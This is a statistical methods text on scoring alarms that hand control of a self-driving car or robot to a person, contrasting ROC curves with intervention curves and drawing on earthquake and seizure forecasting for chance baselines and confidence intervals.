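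The team also tested alarms half a second and one second before the collision became unavoidable, and the area under the ROC curve fell for all three scores as the required warning time increased. One second may be enough for automatic emergency braking, but it is too short for a driver who needs two seconds to react.

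## Why the curve is not a ROC curve when one decision covers many time steps

A driver who needs two seconds to react can't use a takeover that lasts one time step. A realistic takeover covers many steps, so the alarm that starts it also determines who controls the steps that follow, and the curve is then no longer equivalent to a ROC curve.

A ROC curve depends on six assumptions, all of which can fail when one takeover lasts many time steps. It assumes that both axes count the same kind of case, that lowering the threshold only adds alarms, and that the cases are the same at every threshold. It also assumes that the share of positive cases doesn't affect the curve, that choosing randomly between two thresholds gives a point on the straight line between their points, and that the area under the curve is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

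### Crashes on one axis, seconds on the other

In a step-by-step ROC curve for driving, both rates are shares of time steps. In the intervention curve, P is a share of crashes and A is a share of time.

At the middle threshold in the ten recorded drives, the alarm sounds on 15 percent of positive seconds, but ten-second takeovers prevent 75 percent of the crashes. It sounds on 1.1 percent of all seconds, but a person drives 8 percent of the time. One second of alarm makes a person drive for ten seconds, even if it is badly timed, and can prevent a crash if it comes at the right moment.

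An analyst might try to fix this by counting seconds under human control instead of seconds with an alarm. At the middle threshold, the person controls 30 of the 40 positive seconds and 50 of the 960 negative ones. The true-positive rate is 75 percent, the same as P, and the false-positive rate is 5.2 percent. The earlier formula for H also works again, since 0.04 × 0.75 + 0.96 × 0.052 ≈ 0.08.

But the true-positive rate equals P only because every successful takeover in the example begins at second 91 and covers all ten positive seconds. The next table shows ten-second takeovers with other starting times. As before, the crash happens at second 100, and the latest useful takeover begins at second 97.

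| Takeover begins | Positive seconds under human control | Crash averted |
|---|---|---|
| Second 85 | 4 of 10 | No |
| Second 91 | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| Second 95 | 6 of 10 | Yes |
| Second 98 | 3 of 10 | No |

A takeover earns all of the credit for a crash or none of it, so no count of seconds can stand in for P.

### A lower threshold can miss a crash that a higher one prevents

Lowering the threshold can lose a correct alarm when alarms trigger takeovers, though it never does when classifying a set of photographs. Suppose a drive would crash at second 100 and each takeover lasts ten seconds. The warning score exceeds a low threshold from second 85 to second 92, but exceeds a high threshold only at seconds 91 and 92. With the low threshold, the takeover starts at second 85 and ends at second 95, before the crash. With the high threshold, it starts at second 91 and is still in effect at second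 100.

With the high threshold, the person takes over at second 91 and is still driving at second 100, which prevents the crash. With the low threshold, the person takes over at second 85 and hands back control after second 94. By then the score has dropped below even the low threshold, so no new alarm sounds and the car crashes. Both policies use ten seconds of human time, but lowering the threshold reduces P for this drive from 1 to 0. P returns to 1 if the threshold is low enough for the alarm to sound constantly.

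A ROC curve based on alarm seconds would not show this. Both thresholds raise an alarm on the same two positive seconds, so their true-positive rates are equal.

Something similar could happen with real scores. In the first five crashes that Michelmore and colleagues recorded, the car's uncertainty first passed the threshold 3.5, 7.5, 7.0, 6.5 and 6.7 seconds before impact. A five-second takeover starting then would have ended before the crash in four of them. The car was travelling at about 15 miles an hour, so a driver with a two-second reaction time would need about 2.5 seconds to stop for an obstacle. A second alarm after the hand-back would have come at most 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving about enough time to stop in one case and too little in the other three.

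The clearest peaks in uncertainty came later, at 3.0, 5.2, 2.7, 1.2 and 4.5 seconds before impact. Five-second takeovers from those moments would have received credit for three crashes instead of one. No single threshold would have picked out exactly those peaks, but a stricter one would have delayed at least some of the alarms.

Human time can't fall in this way when takeovers have a fixed length. In replay, the first takeover at a lower threshold begins no later than the first at a higher threshold, so it also ends no later. The same then holds for every later takeover in the drive. As the threshold falls, A never rises, but P can go up or down, so the curve may dip as it moves left.

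One way to prevent dips is to restart the ten-second clock at every second with an alarm. The person then has control whenever an alarm has sounded within the last ten seconds, so lowering the threshold can only add human control. In the example, the person would have control from second 85 to second 100 at the low threshold. This would avert the crash and use 16 seconds of human time, compared with 10 at the high threshold.

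Returning control as soon as the score drops below the threshold also prevents dips in replay, but it is less useful here because both takeovers would end at second 92 and miss the crash.

### Each threshold creates its own drives

The ten photographs in the earlier example were the same at every threshold. In a closed-loop test, each threshold produces different drives, because a takeover can delay the car and so cause it to avoid one crash or get into another. The crashes at one threshold are therefore not necessarily a subset of the crashes at another.

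The total operating time also changes with the threshold. In the earlier example of ten robot attempts, rescuing all five failed ones raised the total from 55 to 100 minutes. A threshold that led to only three rescues would give 82 minutes. The values of A at these thresholds would then have different denominators, although they belong to the same curve.

Replay keeps the drives fixed by assuming that a takeover changes nothing afterwards. Kenton and colleagues made a similar assumption in CoinRun, the game where a character can fall into lava. They imagined a human intervening whenever the score passed the threshold, but the recorded game continued as if nobody had stepped in. A single attempt could therefore contribute several correct or false alarms after a person would have taken control. They note that false positives "might waste the human's time", but their ROC curves don't measure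 how much.

### The share of drives that crash

With takeovers, it isn't clear whether to measure the share of positives by drive or by second. Of the ten drives, 40 percent crash, but only 4 percent of all seconds are positive.

The share of drives that crash does affect A, because people may spend more time in control during those drives. The next table gives human time for drives that crash and drives that don't, then the combined human time at two crash rates.

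| Threshold | Human time in drives that would crash | Human time in other drives | H if 4 drives in 10 crash | H if 4 drives in 1,000 crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (strict) | 2.5% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.6 (middle) | 10.0% | 6.7% | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| 0.3 (loose) | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

P is the same at both crash rates, so the points move only horizontally. They move by different proportions, so rescaling the axis can't correct for the change. To correct for it, the analyst has to know how much human time each kind of drive needs.

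### Tossing a coin for each drive or each second

Mixing two thresholds still works for takeovers if the operator picks one with a single coin toss before the drive begins. In the drive where the high threshold prevents the crash and the low one doesn't, a fair coin gives an average P of 0.50.

Flipping the coin again every second gives a very different result. From second 85 to second 90, the score exceeds only the low threshold. If the coin selects that threshold in any of these six seconds, a takeover begins and ends before the crash. The useful takeover at second 91 happens only if the coin selects the high threshold all six times, which has a probability of 1 in 64, so the average P is 0.016.

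How often the coin is tossed also affects how long the human drives. Suppose that in a drive without a crash, the score lies between the two thresholds for eight seconds, and a takeover lasts ten seconds. If the coin is tossed once before the drive, a takeover happens half the time, so the human drives for five seconds on average. If it is tossed every second, a takeover happens unless the high threshold comes up on all eight tosses. The average is almost ten seconds, practically the same as with the low threshold alone.

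### What the area measures

The area under a curve can be read as a ranking probability only if there are pairs of positive and negative cases to rank. The intervention curve has no such pairs because a crash can't be ranked against a second of driving.

With H on the horizontal axis, the area under the intervention curve is the average of P over all human fractions from 0 to 1, weighted equally. For the ten drives, connecting the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.93. Of this, 0.70 comes from the part of the curve where a person drives more than 30 percent of the time, and few operators would want a policy from that part. A perfect policy would have an area of 0.98, because even perfect takeovers need some human time.

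The same warning scores can produce three different areas under the curve, depending on what the analyst counts. Each area is calculated from the three thresholds and the end points.

| Curve | Vertical axis at the middle threshold | Horizontal axis at the middle threshold | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC curve, one case per second | 15% of positive seconds | 0.5% of negative seconds | 0.74 |
| ROC curve, one case per drive | 75% of drives that crash | 67% of other drives | 0.56 |
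| Intervention curve | 75% of crashes | 8% of all time | 0.93 |

The scores might look excellent to a reader who saw only the last figure and nearly worthless to one who saw only the 0.56.

### Taking the whole drive as one case

Treating each drive as one case gives a ROC curve. The label is whether the drive fails, and the score is the highest warning score during the drive. When recorded drives are replayed, changing the threshold doesn't change any drive's label or score, and lowering it never unflags a drive. The area under the curve is again the probability that a randomly chosen failed drive scores higher than a randomly chosen drive that didn't fail, with ties counted as half.

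This is the usual approach in recent research on robot arms. *SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The detector computes a failure score at each step from the model's internal activations. A successful run counts as a false alarm if its score exceeds the threshold at any step, so the area under the ROC curve is based on each run's highest score. On simulated tasks that the detector was not trained on, the better of its two versions had an average area of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

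*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same rule for failed runs, counting a failure as detected if a warning comes at any step. A false alarm near the start of a run therefore counts as a correct detection if the robot later fails for an unrelated reason. In drive 2 of the ten, the alarm at second 31 would count as detecting the crash at second 100, even though the person hands back control after second 40.

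Whole-drive rates also depend heavily on length. Suppose a monitor has a 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm in each second, independently of the others. The probability of at least one false alarm in n seconds is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

The whole-drive false-positive rate is 39 percent for a drive of 100 seconds and 99 percent for one of 1,000 seconds. With ten-second takeovers, the machine would drive for an average of 199 seconds between takeovers, so the share of human time, H, would be about 0.05 for either length. The same random alarms would also count as detecting 39 percent of crashes in the shorter drives.

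Run length can also inflate a detector's apparent accuracy, as it did for the simulated robot arms whose failures were all timeouts. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) compares scores summed from the start of a run with scores summed over a recent window. The running total often gave higher accuracy but much later alarms, and it did best on tasks where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones. The paper concludes that it separated failed runs from successful ones mainly by their length. One version of the detector in *SAFE* also uses a running total, so it is open to the same bias wherever failed runs last longer.

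### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

One false alarm is enough to flag a successful run, so some researchers set thresholds that limit the chance of any alarm during such a run. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, do this with conformal prediction. Their detector, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs. They record its scores on further successful runs and use them to calculate an upper limit that changes over the course of a run. If new runs resemble the recorded ones, the score of a successful run stays below this limit from start to finish with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent.

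If steps are independent, limiting the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent over a run of 100 steps means limiting it to about 0.05 percent per step. For a run of 1,000 steps, the limit is about 0.005 percent per step. A detector calibrated this way for long runs has to be much less sensitive at each step, which may delay its alarms or cause it to miss failures.

The limit on false alarms may not hold when conditions change. In one test, Xu and colleagues had a two-armed robot fold a red towel, starting some runs with the towel crumpled and an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. With limits calculated from ordinary runs, most detection methods did worse in changed conditions like these, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Recalculating the limits from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but an operator may not have such runs when conditions first change.

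Römer and colleagues also tried a simpler threshold, set separately at each time step to limit the share of successful runs that score above it. This doesn't guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate over the whole run. The next table compares the two thresholds, with results averaged over settings that allowed false-alarm rates of 1 to 10 percent. Detection time is the time of the first alarm as a share of the maximum run length.

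| Threshold | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Limit for each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

Both thresholds flagged more than 10 percent of successful runs. Some test runs used changed objects or positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The simpler threshold caught more failures and caught them earlier, but it would have triggered an unnecessary takeover in more than a third of successful runs.

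### Accuracy and the time of the first alarm

A whole-run ROC curve doesn't show when the alarm came, so these studies usually report a detection time as well. In *SAFE*, this is the share of the run that has passed at the first alarm, averaged over failed runs, with a missed failure counted as 1. *SAFE* plots it against balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. Good detectors lie towards the top left, with high accuracy and early alarms. *SAFECAST* (2026), which builds on SAFE, also detects failures at the level of whole runs, with a threshold that varies over time.

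Accuracy and detection time are each misleading on their own. Römer and colleagues point out that a detector could be very accurate by waiting until the last step, or have a perfect detection time by flagging every run immediately. In their test of a robot pushing a chair, an older method came close to flagging every run immediately. It had a detection time of 0.00 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same scores that strategy would get.

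They therefore propose timestep-wise accuracy, which Liu and colleagues adopt as their main measure under the name balanced time-weighted accuracy:

time-weighted accuracy = ½ × (average of (1 − t ÷ T) over failed runs + share of successful runs without an alarm)

Here t is the time of the first alarm, T is the length of the run, and a missed failure contributes zero. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that flags every run at the start.

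Liu and colleagues tested both their own monitor, ReAP, and FIPER, a method by Römer and colleagues, on a robot-control model that succeeded in 53.6 percent of simulated runs. The last two rows of the table follow from the published averages and the formula above.

| | FIPER | ReAP |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Detection time | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Time-weighted accuracy | 0.56 | 0.70 |
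| Failed runs flagged | 69% | 81% |
| Successful runs flagged | 7% | 27% |

FIPER has higher balanced accuracy than ReAP but usually raises its alarm late in the run. ReAP raises its alarm much earlier, but it also flags almost four times as many successful runs.

A serious drawback of time-weighted accuracy for takeovers is that a failed run scores higher the longer the person drives. If the person takes control at the first alarm and keeps it until the end, 1 − t ÷ T is the share of the run under human control. An alarm in the first second therefore scores nearly full credit, even if the robot would have worked well for another five minutes.

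The published figures give a rough estimate of where the two methods would lie on an intervention plot, assuming that all runs are equally long and that the person keeps control from the first alarm to the end of the run. With ReAP, the person is in control for 67 percent of the time in failed runs and between 0 and 27 percent in successful runs, depending on when the false alarms came. A is therefore between 0.54 and 0.69 for ReAP and, by the same calculation, between 0.88 and 0.91 for FIPER.

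P can be at most 0.81 for ReAP and 0.69 for FIPER, because whole-run scoring counts late and accidental alarms as detections. ReAP could therefore prevent more failures than FIPER, but it would need 19 to 37 percentage points more human time. This extra time isn't visible in time-weighted accuracy, where ReAP has a clear lead. A hand-back rule would reduce the human time for both methods, but estimating by how much would require the scores at every step.

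### Marking when a run goes wrong

Some researchers have gone back to scoring individual steps, with better labels. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) watched recorded robot runs frame by frame and marked when each robot first clearly went off course, for example by missing an object or getting stuck. In failed runs, every later step counts as positive. If the robot recovered and finished the task, only the steps between the mistake and the recovery count as positive.

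These labels can reverse the ranking of detectors. Ma and colleagues compared their detector, FailureSpot, with seven others on a robot-control model called π0, using tasks absent from the detectors' training. Of the seven, ActProbe had the largest area under the ROC curve for whole runs (0.695) and the smallest for single steps (0.554). One version of SAFE had areas of 0.677 for whole runs and 0.766 for single steps. The best version of FailureSpot had the largest area on both measures, at 0.818 and 0.905.

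This may be partly because a brief peak in the score can be enough to identify a failed run, while a high step-level area requires high scores throughout the failure. The run-level and step-level labels also differ when a robot recovers from a mistake. If it drops a cup, picks it up again and finishes the task, an alarm during the mistake counts as false at the run level but correct at the step level.

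Step-level scores with these labels are more informative about timing, but they don't measure prevention. Suppose a robot goes wrong a fifth of the way through a run and the alarm sounds continuously from halfway. The alarm covers 50 of the last 80 percent of the run, so the true-positive rate is 63 percent. If the robot broke the cup before the alarm started, P is 0. One short alarm that led to a takeover just after the mistake could give a P of 1, even though the true-positive rate would be close to zero.

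### Counting false alarms per hour

Another approach counts each failure once and measures false alarms per unit of time. Radiologists use a similar method because a scan may contain several tumours and the radiologist may mark any number of places. An ordinary ROC curve for whole scans gives credit for calling a scan abnormal even if the radiologist marked healthy tissue and missed the tumour. The free-response ROC curve plots the share of tumours marked correctly against the average number of false marks per scan.

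For driving, crashes correspond to tumours and hours correspond to scans. At the middle threshold, three of the eight takeovers in the ten drives avert crashes. The other five are false alarms, and five in 1,000 seconds is 18 an hour.

| Threshold | Crashes averted (P) | False alarms per hour | All takeovers per hour | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (strict) | 0.25 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 (middle) | 0.75 | 18 | 28.8 | 0.08 |
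| 0.3 (loose) | 1.00 | 94 | 108 | 0.30 |

Unlike the whole-drive false-positive rate, an hourly rate doesn't automatically rise with the length of the drive. The monitor with a 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm in each second would cause about 17 takeovers an hour whether the drives lasted 100 or 1,000 seconds. An hourly rate is also easy for an operator to understand, and Wang and colleagues used one to set their threshold for everyday driving.

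The horizontal axis of such a curve doesn't naturally end at 1, so the area under the curve depends on where the analyst stops. If takeovers have a fixed length, a lower threshold can fail to prevent a crash that a higher one would have prevented. In closed-loop tests, the drive itself also changes with the threshold.

*Activity Monitoring* (Fawcett and Provost, 1999) introduces a more general curve, the activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC), for systems that watch a stream of events and should raise an alarm soon after something important begins. The horizontal axis is again the number of false alarms per unit of time. The vertical axis is the average score of the correct alarms, under a scoring rule that the analyst chooses. The rule can give less credit to later alarms and no extra credit for repeated alarms about the same event.

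For example, Provost (2001), in lecture slides also titled *Activity Monitoring*, shows the call records of a telephone customer whose calls mostly start in Brooklyn. Early on 10 January 1995, three fraudulent calls from Boston appear on the account within about five minutes. A ROC curve with one case per call counts these as three positives, and an alarm on the last call counts as much as an alarm on the first. But the telephone company is dealing with a single fraud, and an alarm on the first call could prevent the other two.

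A scoring rule for takeovers can be simple. If a takeover that prevents a failure scores 1 and any other scores 0, the vertical axis of the activity-monitoring curve becomes P. The only remaining difference from the intervention curve is the horizontal axis, which counts false alarms instead of human time. The two are connected by

H = takeovers per hour × average takeover length in seconds ÷ 3,600

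At the middle threshold, H is 28.8 × 10 ÷ 3,600 = 0.08. The formula includes both useful and false takeovers because both take up human time. If the same number of takeovers lasted 30 seconds each instead of 10, H would triple to 0.24, but the hourly rate of false alarms wouldn't change. Reporting the hourly rate and the average takeover length alongside the intervention curve lets a reader distinguish between these policies.

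## What a policy without skill would score, and what few crashes can show

A person who takes control at random will sometimes be driving when a crash would have happened. In the ten recorded drives, the middle threshold produces eight ten-second takeovers in 1,000 seconds and averts three of the four crashes. Eight takeovers at random moments would avert some crashes too, and the average number depends on the credit rule.

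### Chance under four credit rules

Suppose a takeover is credited whenever the person is in control at the moment of the crash. If random takeovers cover 8 percent of the time, with every second equally likely to be covered, a crash falls within one with probability 0.08. The chance level of P is therefore H, whether the human time comes in eight takeovers of ten seconds or one of 80.

The rule adopted here also requires the takeover to begin early enough for the person to act. If a takeover lasts L seconds and has to begin at least d seconds before the crash, then

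chance P = H × (1 − d ÷ L)

as long as L is more than d and takeovers don't run into each other. With L = 10 and d = 3, random takeovers covering 8 percent of the time avert 5.6 percent of crashes.

A looser rule credits any takeover that begins in the last 30 seconds, even if the person has already handed back control. If eight takeovers occur at random times in 1,000 seconds, a 30-second window contains 0.24 of them on average. The probability that the window contains none is e^(−0.24), or 0.79, so chance P is 21 percent.

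Some studies credit a single alarm at any step in the warning window. If alarms fall at random on 8 percent of seconds, the probability of no alarm in the last ten seconds is 0.92¹⁰, or 0.43, so chance P is 57 percent. If an alarm anywhere in a 100-second drive counts, chance P is 99.98 percent.

The last column of the table gives the probability that a policy without skill would get credit for at least three crashes out of four.

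| What earns credit | Chance P at H = 0.08 | Three or more of four by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Person in control at the crash | 8% | 0.2% |
| In control at the crash, takeover begun at least 3 seconds before | 5.6% | 0.07% |
| Any ten-second takeover begun in the last 30 seconds | 21% | 3% |
| Any one-second alarm in the last 10 seconds | 57% | 42% |

On a plot of P against H, the diagonal from bottom left to top right marks chance only if a policy earns credit whenever the human is in control at the moment of the crash. Under the rule adopted here, chance falls slightly below the diagonal, so any policy above the diagonal beats chance. Under the two looser rules, even a policy without skill would lie well above the diagonal.

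Simulating random takeovers can understate what a policy without skill would score, because the crashes are at the ends of the drives. If every ten-second takeover must fit inside a 100-second drive, it can begin at any of the first 91 seconds, and only a takeover that begins at second 91 reaches the crash. Eight such takeovers spread over ten drives would avert less than 1 percent of crashes, and almost any policy would look skilful by comparison. Joining the end of each drive to its beginning gives every second the same chance of being under human control. For example, a takeover that begins at second 95 then covers seconds 95 to 100 and seconds 1 to 4.

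### Random and periodic takeovers

Hecker and colleagues compared their failure predictor with handovers at regular intervals. A ten-second takeover every 125 seconds also gives an H of 0.08. If the cycle starts at a random point, the chance that the person is in control at the crash is 10 ÷ 125 = 8 percent, the same as with random takeovers.

Periodic takeovers score higher than random ones under the looser rules because they are evenly spaced. Two random takeovers can fall in the same 30-second window, and the second then adds nothing to the score. With one takeover every 125 seconds, the chance that one begins in the last 30 seconds before a crash is 30 ÷ 125, or 24 percent, compared with 21 percent at random. The gap is much wider for single alarm seconds, since one every 12.5 seconds would fall in the last ten seconds before 80 percent of crashes, compared with 57 percent at random.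 A study that uses a loose rule should compare its policy with periodic alarms as well as random ones.

The starting point of the cycle has to be random in each drive, because a fixed one could match the timing of the crashes. All four crashes in the example happen at second 100, so a policy that always hands over at second 91 would have an H of 0.10 and a P of 1 without using any information about the road. Real drives vary more in length, but robot attempts often end at a fixed time limit.

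### Earthquake prediction

Seismologists have used nearly the same plot for decades. A Molchan diagram, also called an error diagram, plots the share of earthquakes that no alarm covered against the share of time under alarm. These correspond to 1 − P and H, so the diagram is an intervention curve turned upside down. Random alarms lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

Molchan (2008), in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, describes the best possible policy when the total loss is a for each missed event plus b for each unit of time under alarm. Let r be the rate at which events are expected at this moment, given everything observed so far. Over a short step of length δ, an alarm costs b × δ, and going without one costs a × r × δ on average. The alarm is worth its cost when

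r ≥ b ÷ a

The best policy is thus a fixed threshold on the expected rate of events. For a car, if a crash is as bad as ten hours of human driving, a person should have control whenever the expected rate is at least one crash per ten hours. This argument assumes that each time step can be decided separately. If every takeover lasts at least ten seconds, the risk over the whole takeover matters, not only the risk at its start. Molchan likewise derives the link to the ROC curve by letting the step length shrink to zero.

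Earthquake alarms cover places as well as times, so the score expected by chance depends on how places are weighted. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes two versions of the horizontal axis, one that counts every square kilometre equally and one that gives more weight to places with more past earthquakes. Molchan proves that random policies all lie on the diagonal only if each region's weight is its share of the events. With equal weights, a permanent alarm in the most active regions scores better than the diagonal without predicting when earthquakes will happen.

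The same thing can happen on roads. Suppose junctions take up 10 percent of driving time and account for 40 percent of avoidable crashes. A rule that hands over at every junction, without using a warning score, would have an H of 0.10 and a P of up to 0.40, four times the diagonal's value at that H. If the analyst weighted the human time in each kind of place by its share of crashes, this rule would have a weighted H of 0.40 and lie on the diagonal. But an operator pays for human time wherever it occurs, so it makes sense to keep the ordinary axis and plot the junction rule as an extra baseline.

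Such a baseline can be hard to beat. *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions* (Zechar and Jordan, 2008) tested three models on a ten-year experiment in predicting Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. The simplest model only smoothed the map of past earthquakes. Another looked for patterns in recent activity, and the third was the national hazard map, which includes information about known faults. Neither of these two did significantly better than the smoothed map.

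Zechar and Jordan summarise a whole curve with the area skill score, which is the area above the curve on a Molchan diagram. It is 1 for perfect skill and averages 0.5 for random alarms. On the intervention plot, the same score is the area under the curve of P against H.

With few events, the area skill score varies a great deal by luck. If the warning score has no skill, the share of time it spends above its value at an event is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The area skill score for N events is then the average of N such random numbers, with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √(12N). For four crashes the standard deviation is 0.14, and a warning score without skill has about a 9 percent chance of reaching an area skill score of 0.7. For 100 crashes it is 0.03. *The Area Skill Score Statistic for Evaluating Earthquake Predictability Experiments* (Zechar and Jordan, 2010) derives the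 exact distribution for unskilled predictors and shows that a normal distribution approximates it. These figures assume that the warning score alone decides at each moment whether a human takes over, so they are only a guide for ten-second takeovers.

### Seizure forecasting

Seizure prediction is closer to the takeover problem, because its warnings have a duration. Electrodes record a patient's brain activity, and a device turns on a warning when a seizure seems likely. Researchers plot sensitivity (the share of seizures predicted by warnings) against time in warning (the share of time a warning is active). These correspond to P and H, except that a warning doesn't prevent the seizure.

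Seizure prediction researchers learned from experience why a chance level matters. Around the turn of the millennium, several groups reported that they could reliably predict seizures, but more rigorous studies failed to confirm it, according to Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues (2009), in *Seizure prediction*. One concern was a loose rule for counting predictions as correct. *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* notes that if seizures are frequent and the window for a correct prediction is long enough, the sensitivity of an arbitrary algorithm can approach 100 percent. A 2025 study of newborns, *Short-horizon neonatal seizure prediction using EEG-based deep learning*, found that lengthening the window raised the areas under the ROC and precision–recall curves, but also increased the time in warning.

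One common correction, by Schelter and colleagues, uses the rate of false alarms. *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction* gives it as

chance sensitivity ≈ 1 − e^(−false alarms per hour × window in hours)

This calculation gave the 21 percent for takeovers begun in the last 30 seconds. The study of newborns reported a sensitivity of 80 percent at 0.68 false alarms an hour, with a seven-minute window. Random alarms at that rate, with the same window, would have a sensitivity of about 8 percent.

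Snyder and colleagues (2008) instead compared each algorithm with random warnings that take up the same share of time. Suppose warnings start at random at a rate λ and each lasts for a time τ, with a new start during a warning extending it. A moment is free of warnings only if none started within the previous τ, so the time in warning, w, is 1 − e^(−λτ). If a seizure counts as predicted only when a warning began at least a time d earlier, the start must fall in a stretch of length τ − d. When d is short compared with the time between warnings, this gives

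chance sensitivity ≈ 1 − (1 − w)^(1 − d ÷ τ)

If d is zero, the right-hand side equals w, which is the diagonal. If w is small, the right-hand side is close to w × (1 − d ÷ τ), which matches the formula for takeovers.

In *Patient Specific Seizure Prediction System Using Hilbert Spectrum and Bayesian Networks Classifiers*, Ozdemir and Yildirim (2014) required at least five minutes between an alarm and the seizure, and each warning lasted 40 minutes. Their system predicted 84 of 87 seizures, or 97 percent, and spent 13.9 percent of the time in warning. The formula gives a chance sensitivity of 12 percent, so chance can't explain their result.

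Continuous recordings have given much weaker results. Acharya, Conrad and colleagues (2025), in *Multiscale predictive modeling robustly improves the accuracy of pseudo-prospective seizure forecasting*, ran six existing methods on days to weeks of recordings from five hospital patients. Each warning began when the score passed the threshold and lasted 30 minutes, and a seizure counted as predicted if it came during a warning. The median area under the curve of sensitivity against time in warning was about 0.35. It rose to about 0.5 when the team added models that forecast how the brain signals and the estimated risk would change over the following minutes.

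When the team trained the same methods on randomly shuffled labels, they got areas of only 0.3 to 0.4. By that standard, the existing methods were at about chance level and the improved ones were somewhat better, though the improved ones would look worthless if chance were taken to be 0.5. Acharya and colleagues attribute the low chance level to the fixed 30-minute warnings, but that explanation seems incomplete, because warnings of any length would cover seizures in proportion to total warning time if they were placed independently of the seizures. Running an unskilled score through the whole procedure is therefore safer than relying on a formula, since it includes effects that nobody has worked out.

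Random warnings can still be too easy a comparison. *Rhythms in longitudinal thalamic recordings are linked to seizure risk* (2026) tested forecasts for seven people with implanted electrodes. Forecasts based on the timing of slow cycles in the brain signal did no better than chance in anyone, and forecasts that also used the strength of the cycles beat chance in four people. Forecasts based on the patients' seizure diaries alone beat chance in five. A warning score for a car should likewise have to beat what the operator could predict from the route, the weather and the time of day.

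### Moving a policy's own takeovers

Random takeovers of a standard length may differ from a policy's real ones in ways unrelated to skill. *Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy* therefore used a random baseline with the same warning length, the same rule for extending warnings and the same total time in warning as the algorithm under test. A simpler way to match them is to move the policy's own alarms to different times.

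Andrzejak and colleagues call the moved alarms surrogates, and recommend that they keep every feature of the original alarms that could affect the score without reflecting predictive power. They tested this on artificial seizures and predictors, so they knew which predictors had skill. Surrogates were about as good as formulas at detecting real skill, but the formulas sometimes gave too many false positives when alarms were far apart, even for random predictors that met all the formulas' assumptions.

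For takeovers, one method is to shift all the takeovers in a drive by the same random amount, with the end of the drive joined to its beginning. scitex-seizure-metrics' *Sensitivity vs Time-in-Warning*, the documentation of a software package for seizure forecasting, describes this kind of shift. It keeps the number of takeovers, their lengths and the gaps between them. The analyst repeats the shift B times, counts how often the shifted takeovers do at least as well as the real ones, and calculates

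p = (1 + that count) ÷ (1 + B)

Another method swaps whole takeover schedules between drives, so each takeover still begins at the same second. The next table shows the results of three methods at the middle threshold, under this report's credit rule.

| Baseline | Chance P | Three or more of four by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers placed anywhere in the ten drives | 5.6% | 0.07% |
| Takeovers shifted within each drive | 7.0% | 0.07% |
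| Schedules exchanged between drives | 30% | 3% |

Shifting gives a slightly higher chance level than placing takeovers anywhere because it keeps the extra takeovers in the drives that crash. Exchanging schedules gives a far higher chance level, because three of the ten schedules include a takeover at second 91, so each crash has a 30 percent chance of getting one. The policy still does better because it didn't request a takeover at second 91 in the drives that ended well. But much of its apparent skill could come from timing takeovers by the clock, since crashes happen near second 100. If drives vary in length and failures aren't tied to the clock, the three baselines should give similar results.

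Every one of these tests also treats failures as unrelated to past events, which may be wrong. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, point out that the usual tests keep the predictions fixed and randomise the earthquakes, as if the predictions didn't depend on earlier earthquakes. Earthquakes cluster, so a rule that raised an alarm after every earthquake would pass such a test even though it couldn't predict when a cluster would start. Seizures cluster too. *Online Prediction of Lead Seizures from iEEG Data* counts only seizures that follow a long seizure-free period, because later ones in a cluster are much easier to predict. Similarly, if a delivery robot gets stuck five times at the same kerb in ten minutes, an analyst could count only the first.

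### How little a few crashes show

Averting three of four crashes with 8 percent human time is very unlikely to be luck, but four crashes say little about the true value of P. The exact 95 percent confidence interval, which comes from the binomial distribution, runs from 19 to 99 percent. The lower end is the value of P at which a policy would avert three or more of four crashes only 2.5 percent of the time:

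4P³(1 − P) + P⁴ = 0.025, so P = 0.194

The upper end is the value at which it would avert three or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time:

1 − P⁴ = 0.025, so P = 0.994

| Crashes averted | Estimate of P | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 (strict threshold) | 25% | 1% to 81% |
| 3 of 4 (middle threshold) | 75% | 19% to 99% |
| 4 of 4 (loose threshold) | 100% | 40% to 100% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 59% to 87% |
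| 300 of 400 | 75% | 70% to 79% |

The intervals for all three thresholds include every value from 40 to 81 percent, so with only four crashes, the shape of the example's intervention curve is very uncertain. A million more kilometres without a crash would improve the estimate of A but leave the interval for P unchanged.

A policy has to avert 29 crashes out of 29 to show with 95 percent confidence that P is at least 90 percent. If P were 90 percent, the probability of 29 successes in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 percent, and the probability of 28 in a row would be 5.2 percent. With one miss, the policy has to avert 45 of 46. Showing that P is at least 99 percent takes 299 crashes without a miss. Schwall and colleagues found one actual or simulated contact per 130,000 miles for Waymo. At that rate, 29 contacts would take about 3.8 million miles and 299 would take about 39 million.

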